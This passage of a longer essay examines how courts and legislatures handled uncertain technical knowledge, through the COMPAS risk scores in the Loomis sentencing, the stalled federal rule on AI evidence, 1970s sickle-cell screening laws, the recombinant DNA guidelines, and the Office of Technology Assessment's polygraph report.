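The litigation over silicone breast implants shows what the rule can do. Thousands of women claimed that silicone had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, and each side had its own experts. In 1996 Sam Pointer, the federal judge in Alabama who was managing the cases, appointed four neutral scientists: an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. They reviewed the research for two years and reported in late 1998 that it did not show implants caused these diseases. The lawyers questioned them on video so courts around the country could use their testimony. A committee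 of the Institute of Medicine reached much the same conclusion in 1999.

The panel also had the problems that judges had feared. It came late, after manufacturers had agreed to a settlement worth billions of dollars in 1994 and Dow Corning, one of the largest, had gone bankrupt in 1995. The plaintiffs' lawyers then discovered that one of the four panel members had financial ties to a manufacturer and tried to have the panel's findings excluded, but Pointer refused. Few disputes are large enough to justify so much effort, and the sentencing of one defendant certainly is not.

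### The Loomis case

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the state's Department of Corrections gave the judge a report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by the company Northpointe.

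COMPAS combines a person's criminal record with answers from an interview and compares them with data on other offenders. It scores the risks of misconduct before trial, reoffending and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. The scores describe how people with a similar background tend to behave. According to the department's guidance, someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. Northpointe treats the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

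Loomis scored high on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

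Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he could not challenge a secret formula. David Thompson, a defence expert, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the report. Under the ruling, a judge may consider a COMPAS score as one factor among several, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely stay in the community, and the judge must give reasons for the sentence that are independent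 of the score. The court declined to consider Loomis's argument that COMPAS would fail the Daubert test, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

Judges in Wisconsin must now receive five written warnings with every COMPAS score. They learn that Northpointe has kept the formula secret, that scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have "raised questions" about whether the tool rates minority offenders' risk too high. They also learn that nobody has yet checked the national comparison data against Wisconsin's population, and that Northpointe designed COMPAS for the Department of Corrections, not for sentencing.

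The research before the court was mixed. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study in the same state found that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher on the general scale than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The violence scale was less accurate. Another study found that age, sex, age at first arrest and number of arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. Bradley wrote in a footnote that the court was "not in a position to evaluate" the reliability of such studies.

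Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without giving a reason, although its opinion cites Northpointe's user guide. Abrahamson thought the company's commercial interest might explain the refusal, but said the court could have taken that interest into account and "needed all the help it could get".

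Simple overconfidence does not fit these facts well. The justices knew that they did not understand COMPAS and said so. They also turned down Northpointe's brief. Refusing advice is usually good evidence of certainty, but here they may only have distrusted the company. A neutral expert would have met that objection, but neither the expert nor the brief would have helped them much in understanding the formula if Northpointe still refused to disclose it.

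Any overconfidence in Loomis was about what judges can do with a warning, where the court was much surer of itself. Bradley wrote that the warnings "will enable sentencing courts to better assess the weight" of the scores, but cited no test of whether they would.

### Whether warnings change how judges use scores

Loomis's own sentencing gives some reason to doubt that written warnings work. The report contained one, but the judge still named the score among his reasons for ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that he had given the score "little or no weight", based largely on his own later account.

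People are poor at recognizing what has influenced their judgments. In the anchoring test by Guthrie and colleagues, judges set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Some of them first had to rule on an argument that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The argument was plainly wrong, yet these judges awarded $882,000 on average, against $1,249,000 from the others. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in Loomis that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, but an appeal court has no way to tell which a judge did if the judge doesn't know.

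A 2017 Harvard Law Review comment, also titled *State v. Loomis*, predicted that the warnings would fail. It argued that judges feel pressure to use the scores because official bodies endorse them, and that the warnings give judges no guidance on how much to discount a score. The warning about minority offenders is an example. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, had reported that among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly marked black defendants as likely reoffenders nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Statisticians soon pointed out that such a gap can arise even when a given score means the same thing for both groups, as in this invented example with 100 people per group.

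| | High scores | High scorers who reoffend | Low scores | Low scorers who reoffend | Non-reoffenders with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 20 of 60 (33 percent) |
| Group B | 20 | 12 | 80 | 16 | 8 of 72 (11 percent) |

In both groups, 60 percent of high scorers and 20 percent of low scorers reoffend, so the scores are equally accurate for each group. But people in group A who would never have reoffended are three times as likely to get a high score as those in group B. It is hard to say whether that is unfair, and a judge who has read only that studies "raised questions" cannot tell whether to lower a black defendant's score, or by how much.

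Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the Wisconsin warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They showed 878 Americans with jury experience fifty real cases for which the researchers knew whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend. Participants saw a machine's prediction, with or without the warnings, and decided whether to grant bail. The warnings changed their estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions, and did not make them better at spotting future reoffenders. Using plainer language or telling people how inaccurate the predictions were made little difference. Participants followed the machine less only when they received striking graphical warnings together with feedback and payment for accuracy. This was harmful, because they mostly rejected the advice when it was closer to the truth.

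The Canadian analysts' calibration course had a similar result.

The participants were not judges, who have more practice and have to give reasons. Research on judges is only a little more encouraging. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich found that several kinds of evidence influenced judges even after they had ruled it out, although they ignored some, such as an improperly obtained confession. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia, who receive risk scores for some offenders. These judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores than they otherwise would have, but they also often departed from the scores, especially to be lenient to the young. So judges can resist a score when they have a reason of their own, but the five Wisconsin warnings do not give them such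 a reason for any particular defendant.

### Judges who declared their limits

Some judges have openly acknowledged the limits of their technical knowledge. In Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics (2013), the Supreme Court considered whether a company could patent human genes linked to breast cancer. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the outcome but would not join the passages on molecular biology, which he could not affirm "on my own knowledge or even my own belief". After reading the lower courts' opinions and the expert briefs, he affirmed only that the isolated DNA was identical to the same stretch of DNA in the body, and that complementary DNA, a version made in the laboratory, does not normally occur in nature.

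Scalia thus stated only the science the ruling needed, but even that was open to dispute. A lower-court judge with a doctorate in chemistry had argued that cutting DNA out of a chromosome makes it a different molecule, so Scalia still had to take a side on the central scientific question, despite his modesty about the details.

In Gonzalez v. Google (2023), the Supreme Court considered whether a law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts also covers algorithms that recommend those posts. Justice Elena Kagan said at the hearing that the justices were "not like the nine greatest experts on the internet" and suggested that the question might be one for Congress. The Court left it undecided.

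These judges' actions are better evidence of modesty than their words. Scalia withheld his signature, and the Court in Gonzalez avoided a ruling that might have changed how much of the internet works. Its official reason, however, was only that the plaintiffs' claims seemed to fail anyway under another decision issued the same day. Courts also cannot always decline to rule. The judges in ACLU v. Reno responded to an unfamiliar technology by hearing evidence about it, and those who had to decide whether an AI model contains copies of its training data could not leave the matter to a legislature.

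### The stalled rule on AI evidence

The US federal courts have been considering whether they need a special rule for evidence from AI models. If an expert witness relies on an AI model, Rule 702 already requires the judge to check that the model is reliable. The difficulty arises when no expert is involved. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

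Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee that proposes changes to the rules of evidence. In August 2025 the committee published a draft Rule 707, under which "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the same standards as an expert's testimony. Of the 59 written comments it received, three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and some feared that the rule would create a way to bring in AI evidence without an expert.

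The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. It now covers only artificial intelligence and would normally require an expert to explain how the model reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. An accompanying note suggests that judges ask whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system.

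COMPAS would have done badly on some of these questions in 2016, since nobody had validated it for Wisconsin. But Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis even if Wisconsin had adopted it, because the rules of evidence did not apply at his sentencing.

The committee did not send the new draft out for comment. Its members disagreed less about the wording than about whether they knew enough yet, and they chose to hear from AI specialists and trial lawyers first. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it also decided in June to hold the rule back for further study. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, submitted by a group that campaigns on civil litigation rules, describes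 a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The committee has been equally slow to act on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. When it surveyed federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. A narrow majority of the others still wanted the rules changed, which suggests that many of them would welcome more guidance.

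Waiting for evidence and expert advice avoids overconfidence, but in the meantime each trial judge has to decide alone. The Justice Department considers that acceptable. Its representative told Furman's committee that AI evidence offered without an expert was still a hypothetical problem, and that judges could already demand an expert if they needed one. A federal public defender replied that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence in their cases. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised on the draft, warned that under the current rules a judge could admit an AI model's analysis through a lay witness without checking its reliability.

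## Genetics in the 1970s: sickle-cell screening laws and recombinant DNA rules

In the early 1970s American lawmakers faced two new developments in genetics. A cheap blood test could identify people who carried the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, and biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms. Several states passed laws that forced people to take the blood test. With the new DNA technique, scientists acted first by stopping some of their own experiments, and this led to rules that officials loosened as evidence came in.

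### One copy of a gene or two

Sickle-cell anaemia is an inherited disease of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Everyone inherits one copy of the relevant gene from each parent. People with two sickle copies have the disease, which causes pain, infections and often an early death. People with one sickle copy and one normal copy are carriers. Their condition is called sickle-cell trait, and they are nearly always healthy. Each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of having the disease and a one in two chance of being a carrier.

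About 1 in 12 African Americans carry sickle-cell trait and about 1 in 600 have the disease, according to *Setting the Stage*, the opening chapter of the National Academies' 1994 review of genetic testing. These figures are consistent, because if people choose partners without regard to the gene, the chance that both partners are carriers and their child inherits a sickle copy from each is 1/12 × 1/12 × 1/4, or 1 in 576.

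Sickledex, a solubility test that many programmes used, showed only whether blood contained sickle haemoglobin, so it could not distinguish carriers from people with the disease. Of 600 African Americans who took such a test, about 50 carriers and one person with the disease would test positive, so all but one of the positive results would come from healthy people. Anyone who took a positive result as a sign of illness was making the same mistake as the judges who misjudged the loose barrel.

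### Statutes that named the wrong condition

Some legislatures wrote this confusion into law. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 15A*, which is still in the state's online code, requires a blood test at school entry for any child whom the health commissioner considers susceptible to "the disease known as sickle cell trait or sickle cell anemia". The statute treats the trait and the anemia as one disease, but the trait is not a disease.

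New York's *Test to determine the presence of sickle cell anemia* applied to anyone seeking a marriage licence who was "not of the Caucasian, Indian or Oriental race". Its stated purpose was to discover sickle-cell anaemia, but adults with the disease would usually have known about it for years. A couple might not know whether they were both carriers, yet the statute doesn't mention carriers. It did exempt religious objectors and bar officials from refusing a licence because of a positive test.

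The medical historian Howard Markel reports in *Scientific Advances and Social Risks* that the District of Columbia called sickle-cell disease a "communicable disease". One state legislature advocated immunisation against it. States already required vaccinations before school and syphilis tests before marriage, and some legislators seem to have extended those rules to a disease that nobody can catch. This would be another case of people modelling a new technology on an older one.

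Historians disagree about how many states compelled testing. The National Academies' review counted seven, plus ten with voluntary laws, while Markel counted twelve and the District of Columbia between 1970 and 1972.

Compulsory testing could achieve little. Most of the people tested were schoolchildren or young adults, and doctors would probably have diagnosed those with the disease already. No treatment at the time depended on early detection, and until 1978 doctors had no safe and cheap way to diagnose the disease before birth. Carriers who wanted to be sure of not having a child with the disease had to choose a different partner or have no children.

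### What happened to carriers

Insurers refused health and life cover to some carriers, employers turned them away, and the Air Force Academy would not admit them. Markel attributes all of this to confusion between the trait and the disease, but it is hard to say how much of it the state laws caused. *Genomic medicine in the military* traces the armed forces' restrictions to the deaths of four Navy recruits, all carriers, who were training at altitude. In 1970 a military safety committee limited what carriers could do in aviation, diving and the special forces. In 1981 the Defense Department ordered the services to drop these limits because the evidence for them was conflicting. The state laws still made matters worse, because they produced test results without ensuring that anyone kept them confidential or explained them.

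Many African Americans concluded that the real aim was to stop carriers from having children, and some called the programmes genocidal. Markel thinks the distrust lasted. In Rochester, New York, in the 1980s, fewer than half of the pregnant African American women at risk of having a child with sickle-cell disease used prenatal diagnosis, though some may have declined for other reasons, such as opposition to abortion.

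Critics of the laws usually said that carriers were perfectly healthy, which was a slight overstatement. The National Academies' *Addressing Sickle Cell Disease* (2020) lists rare but serious complications of the trait, including chronic kidney disease and muscle breakdown during extreme exertion.

### The federal act and the move to voluntary testing

Congress made a similar mistake in 1972 but did much less harm. The U.S. Congress's National Sickle Cell Anemia Control Act (1972) begins by stating that the disease "afflicts approximately two million American citizens". President Richard Nixon's *Statement on Signing the National Sickle Cell Anemia Control Act* gave two million as the number of carriers and 25,000 to 50,000 as the number of patients. By those figures, Congress had overstated the number of patients by a factor of 40 to 80. Nixon wrongly said that the disease strikes only black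 people, when people of Mediterranean descent can have it too.

The drafters of the act had some grasp of the difference, since they correctly stated in their next finding that the disease is likely to strike a quarter of the children of two people with the trait. The act authorised $85 million for screening and education and $30 million for research over three years, and the inflated figure may have helped to win that money. But the act made participation "wholly voluntary", and grant applicants had to keep results confidential and give the community a say in the programme. Screening programmes also had to offer counselling to people with the disease or the trait.

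These conditions applied only to programmes that took money under the act. They did not repeal the state laws, and in the late 1970s at least one state still did some screening without informed consent.

Scientific reviews continued the move towards voluntary testing. In 1975 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that much genetic screening was premature, haphazard or ill-informed. In 1983 the President's Commission's *Screening and Counseling for Genetic Conditions* asked everyone involved to respect autonomy, privacy and equity. In 1992 the Office of Technology Assessment's *Cystic Fibrosis and DNA Tests* compared several screening programmes and listed compulsion among the reasons the sickle-cell ones had failed. It contrasted them mainly with voluntary screening for Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal childhood disorder that is most common among Jews of eastern European descent.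 Organisers of the Tay-Sachs programme consulted rabbis and doctors first, ran pilot studies and offered counselling. By 1992 the number of cases in that population in the United States and Canada had fallen by more than 90 percent.

The comparison does not prove that Tay-Sachs screening went better because it was voluntary. A prenatal test was available to Tay-Sachs carriers but not to sickle-cell carriers. Jewish leaders ran the Tay-Sachs programmes, whereas white outsiders controlled most of the sickle-cell ones. In Cyprus, screening for a blood disease related to sickle-cell succeeded even though the Orthodox Church required couples to take the test before it would bless their marriage.

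A 1986 trial showed that giving penicillin to infants with sickle-cell disease prevented deaths, and by 2006 every state screened newborns for it. So the early laws were not wrong to look for the disease, but they erred in testing people who had little use for the result and in treating people who tested positive as ill, when most of them were healthy.

### Whether the legislators were overconfident

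Researchers had shown by 1949 that sickle-cell disease requires two copies of the gene. The South Carolina Legislature handled the subject well in 1972. Its *Sickle cell anemia education and prevention program* made testing voluntary, offered counselling to carriers and referred people with the disease for treatment. The North Carolina General Assembly (1973) was less precise, grouping the trait and the disease as "sickle cell syndrome", but it also made testing voluntary and told a council to study the subject before recommending further laws.

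Asking an ordinary doctor might not have been enough, since one in seven of the 160 physicians in a 1974 survey that Markel cites thought the trait was a disease. Knowing the science did not guarantee good judgment either. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate who had helped to discover the molecular cause of the disease, understood that carriers had only a "single dose" of the gene. Yet in 1968 he proposed tattooing a symbol on the foreheads of young carriers so that two of them would not fall in love.

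The best sign of the state legislators' overconfidence is their use of compulsion. A legislator who doubted whether the trait was a disease would have had a reason to ask before ordering children to take a test for it. They seem to have asked few experts, and Philip Reilly, a lawyer and geneticist whom Markel quotes, blamed hasty drafting. But haste can have political causes. According to *Newborn Screening for SCD in the USA and Canada*, screening began under growing pressure from African American advocacy groups, who wanted governments to stop neglecting the disease. Supporting a cheap test was an easy response, and a legislator could vote for it without any firm belief about genetics. The statutes prove that the legislators were ignorant, and overconfidence probably explains the compulsion, though nobody measured it. Protests and medical criticism corrected the policy within a few years,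 although the Massachusetts wording has survived for half a century.

### The scientists' pause and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. By 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He held off when other biologists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, which nobody knew. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* adds that many of the researchers doing this work were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms.

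*Trust in Science* describes a letter published in July 1974, in which Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines. No law required biologists to put off the experiments, but they seem to have done so.

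About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. *Asilomar Goes Underground* notes that they discussed the conditions under which the research should go ahead, not whether it should, although some scientists who were not there disagreed with that aim. They settled on two principles, that scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and that the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

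The NIH turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful working practices, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. They also set three levels of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3, based on how poorly the host bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. Scientists could use less of one kind of containment if they used more of the other. Inserting random pieces of monkey DNA, for example, required either P4 with EK2 bacteria or P3 with the weaker EK3 bacteria, while DNA from most other mammals required only P3 with EK2. The NIH reasoned that DNA from animals closely related to humans was more likely to contain a virus that could infect people. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment outright.

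All these levels were guesses, and the people who wrote them said so. The scientists had also acted on their uncertainty in 1974, when they halted promising research of their own even though competitors might have carried on. The sickle-cell legislators could have looked up the answer to their question in a textbook, but the scientists could not, because no one had yet done the experiments that would settle theirs.

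### The citizens' board in Cambridge

The federal guidelines did not settle the matter in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a special laboratory for the research. The city council held two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976. At the second, on 7 July, it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion*, an account in Science for the People, a magazine of politically radical scientists. The council also voted to set up its own board to examine the question.

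The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had reasons unrelated to science for opposing the research. He had a long feud with the universities and, as The Economist's *One city's concern* recalled, liked to threaten to turn Harvard Yard into a car park. Some scientists also opposed the research, including the Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate George Wald. The council therefore had experts on both sides and no obvious way to choose between them.

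James Sullivan, the city manager, had to organise the board. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) wrote that some people wanted it to include supporters and opponents of the research alongside neutral citizens. He rejected this because he thought it would divide the board into hostile camps. He picked residents with no stake in the dispute, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, says that none of them had done biological research. It says the board had seven members, although a report from the time gives eight.

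The board met twice a week for four months. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 its members agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Vellucci asked the council to extend the ban by another 90 days but got only 30, as Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*. In February the council adopted almost all of the board's proposals.

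Under the new rules, laboratories could work at physical containment levels up to P3 with EK2 bacteria, and the city prohibited anything that needed stronger containment. Dalton wrote in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that a permanent committee of five would oversee all such research in Cambridge. This extended oversight to private companies, which had been free to ignore the federal guidelines because those bound only institutions that took NIH money.

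The board spent a hundred hours on a single technical question, far more than most legislators could. Its members also knew at the start that they did not know the answer, unlike the angrier council members on either side. But the case cannot show how well the board weighed the evidence. According to Cambridge Day, the data favoured the scientists who wanted to proceed, but those scientists also argued with more polish. Since the hazard turned out to be small, a board that had merely followed the better speakers would have reached the same answer.

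### How the rules loosened

The NIH began to reconsider its guidelines within a year and a half. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most of the experiments used. After more than fifty years in laboratories, K-12 had largely lost the ability to colonise the human gut. The specialists concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn it into a germ that could cause an epidemic. That December the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public meeting on relaxing the rules, which drew an overflow crowd, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Recombinant DNA* (1977).

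Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested one of the original fears. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice hardly ever became infected. The experiment covered only one virus and one host, but it was the kind of test that Berg had asked for in his letter.

Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They lowered the required containment for most experiments, exempted some altogether, and added more members of the public to the NIH's advisory committee. After further revisions, most recombinant DNA experiments needed no special precautions by 1982. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, had long since decided that the alarm was a mistake. If he was right, the scientists had overestimated the danger, which is the opposite of the excessive optimism of Lin's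 weapons officials.

Congress came close to replacing the guidelines with a statute in 1977, when members introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission with a majority of non-scientists, while Representative Paul Rogers preferred to leave regulation to the health department. None of the bills passed. Their supporters disagreed about who should be in charge and whether federal law should override local rules like those in Cambridge. Biologists lobbied hard and offered new evidence. They had the conclusions from Falmouth, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford circulated results suggesting that bacteria could join foreign DNA without human help, which would mean that the technique only copied a natural process. Critics replied that Cohen had set up the experiment to favour that result. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September, citing the new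 evidence.

The evidence is difficult to separate from the lobbying because the same scientists supplied both. Kennedy may have changed his mind for scientific reasons, or because he no longer had the votes. Either way, the rules stayed with an agency that could change them without asking Congress.

### What Asilomar left out

Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The people who wanted to do the research had decided how dangerous it was and what precautions would be enough. The NIH then enforced the rules, even though it also funded the research and wanted it to succeed. Cambridge partly answered this criticism. *Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that the city changed the issue from national research policy to local public health, in which a laboratory's neighbours had a say.

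A related objection is that the agenda was too narrow. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the American debate, people in the early 1970s were asking whether altered organisms would endanger public health, whether it was ethical to move genes between species, and whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of humans. The organisers of the 1975 meeting confined it to laboratory safety and deliberately set aside biological weapons and the engineering of humans. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in 1973, had discussed social and ethical questions about genetic engineering.

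Berg later defended the narrow agenda on the grounds that the meeting was short and safety was the urgent problem. That is reasonable for a four-day meeting in 1975, when 140 people were unlikely to agree about human engineering. It is less convincing as a defence of what followed, because no body with comparable authority took up the other questions. Those questions returned with CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, and *Trust in Science* describes scientists responding in much the same way: they talked privately, published a call for a ban and then held a conference. The critics' point also limits what the case shows about overconfidence, because the scientists in 1975 admitted uncertainty about the biology but were quite sure that the meeting should be about biology.

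### Why the DNA rules worked better

Admitting uncertainty helped, but it can't fully explain why some of these laws did little harm. The sickle-cell act of 1972 stated a false figure as fact, yet it did little harm because it left people free to refuse. North Carolina's law did not clearly distinguish the trait from the disease, but it was similarly cautious in practice. The design of both laws protected people from lawmakers' mistakes, however sure the lawmakers were of their knowledge.

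A better explanation is that the guidelines were easier to revise than the statutes. The NIH could lower a containment level after publishing a proposal and hearing comments, whereas repealing a statute required a legislature to take up the issue again. But someone also had to want the change. The biologists were burdened by their own rules, and they understood the evidence and had access to the officials in charge. The children who had to take sickle-cell tests had neither advantage, and their communities had to resort to protests and boycotts.

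Luck also mattered. If recombinant bacteria had been dangerous, some of the containment might have failed, and people would now remember Asilomar as the meeting that let the research resume. Legislators were lucky with compulsory testing for phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited disorder that causes severe intellectual disability unless a baby starts a special diet early. According to the National Academies' 1994 review, most states made newborn testing compulsory before anyone had proved that the diet worked. The test missed some babies who had the disorder, and a few who did not have it died or suffered permanent damage on the diet. It took ten years to get convincing evidence, although a two-year trial with 14 children would have been enough. The diet did work, and many more children benefited than were harmed. These legislators had gone just as far ahead of the evidence as those who compelled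 sickle-cell testing, but few people cite the PKU laws as an example of overconfidence.

The NIH could relax its rules quickly because it had the power to change them and scientists were collecting the evidence it needed to do so. The small hazard alone does not explain the speed, since harmless things can stay under strict regulation for decades, as cars did under the British red flag law. Nobody found out whether the arrangement would have worked for tightening the rules, because every major revision gave biologists more freedom, which most of them wanted. If the mice had fallen ill, the NIH would have had to tighten its rules against the wishes of the scientists who advised it, many of whom by then had careers that depended on the technique.

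## The Office of Technology Assessment and the officials it contradicted

In the dispute over recombinant DNA, Congress got much of its evidence from biologists who wanted looser rules. Senator Edward Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees took expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money on it. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment so that it would have experts of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* recounts that Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that members were "outmanned and outgunned" by the federal agencies and needed to be "much more sure" of themselves to challenge agency witnesses properly. By 1995 the office had produced about 750 reports and papers, and some of them contradicted officials who seemed very sure of their plans.

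### How the office worked

Most studies began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, who might be acting for the committee's senior minority member. The office's director and its board could also start a study. The board had twelve voting members, split equally between the two chambers and the two parties. It had to approve every full assessment before work began and again before publication.

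Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, describes how the office produced its assessments. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Warner attacked some of the office's work but considered its quality controls generally careful. A small staff team ran each project and contracted much of the research out to universities and companies. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labour and consumer groups usually met three times to criticise the work. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders, including the agencies concerned, might then review the draft. The team could reject their criticisms, but the board received a memo listing the main ones and the office's answers. A full assessment took one to two years and cost about $500,000 on average.

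The finished report set out policy options and their likely effects but did not recommend one. Jon Peha, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later defended this practice, arguing that many members of Congress do not want to be told what to do and would rather have an account they can trust of the pros and cons.

The advisory panel and the outside review were most likely to expose an overconfident claim, because opponents have a reason to look for a missing study or a situation in which a device would fail. The memo to the board made such objections harder to ignore. The board itself mainly guarded against partisanship. Offering options was a weaker safeguard, because an official can read a list of choices without learning that he is wrong, though he may see that he has considered only one of them.

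The office's main weakness was that it depended on requests. A committee chair who felt sure about a technology had little reason to ask for a study. The staff partly made up for this by suggesting studies to committees, and a Senate aide complained to Warner that the office was continually "lobbying" legislators to request them. Warner repeats this as a criticism, but suggesting studies let the office reach chairs who saw no need for one.

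### Lie detectors for federal employees

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan authorised federal agencies to make employees take polygraph tests when investigating leaks of classified information. The Defense Department drafted rules for testing people with access to its most sensitive secrets, whether or not anyone suspected them. In October the administration extended this kind of screening to the whole government. Employees who refused could lose their access. The National Security Agency and the CIA already screened staff this way and believed it worked. In a 1980 survey, an intelligence committee had called the polygraph the most productive method of background investigation.

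Jack Brooks, the Democrat who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether the science supported these plans. The office answered nine months later in *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983). A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. No known bodily response is unique to lying, so the examiner must infer deception from the pattern of responses.

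The advisory panel included David Raskin and David Lykken, psychologists on opposite sides of the scientific dispute, as well as a trade union official and the president of a leading polygraph firm. The intelligence agencies, the FBI and the American Polygraph Association supplied information or reviewed drafts.

The office found only four studies of screening. All had serious flaws, and none tested the government's proposed uses. The 1980 survey had measured whether the polygraph was useful, for instance in producing confessions, and not whether its results were correct. The evidence was better for investigations of a particular crime, where the test did better than chance. Even there, the share of guilty people it correctly identified ranged from about 35 to 100 percent across the 24 studies that met the office's minimum standards.

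The office also calculated how likely it was that an employee who failed the test was guilty. If one employee in 1,000 is leaking secrets and the test is right 99 percent of the time, it will probably catch the leaker, but about ten of the 999 innocent employees will also fail. An employee who fails therefore has only about a 9 percent chance of being the leaker. If the test is right 90 percent of the time, about 100 innocent employees will fail, and the chance drops below 1 percent. Officials who expected screening to identify traitors may have made the same mistake as the judges who misjudged the loose barrel.

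The government did retreat, but it is unclear how much the office contributed. Congress had delayed the Pentagon's plan before the memorandum appeared, and in early 1984 the White House suspended the polygraph part of Reagan's directive. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stopped most private employers from screening job applicants with lie detectors but let them test employees they reasonably suspected of a particular theft. This resembles the office's distinction between screening and investigating a known incident, and supporters of the law cited the office's work.

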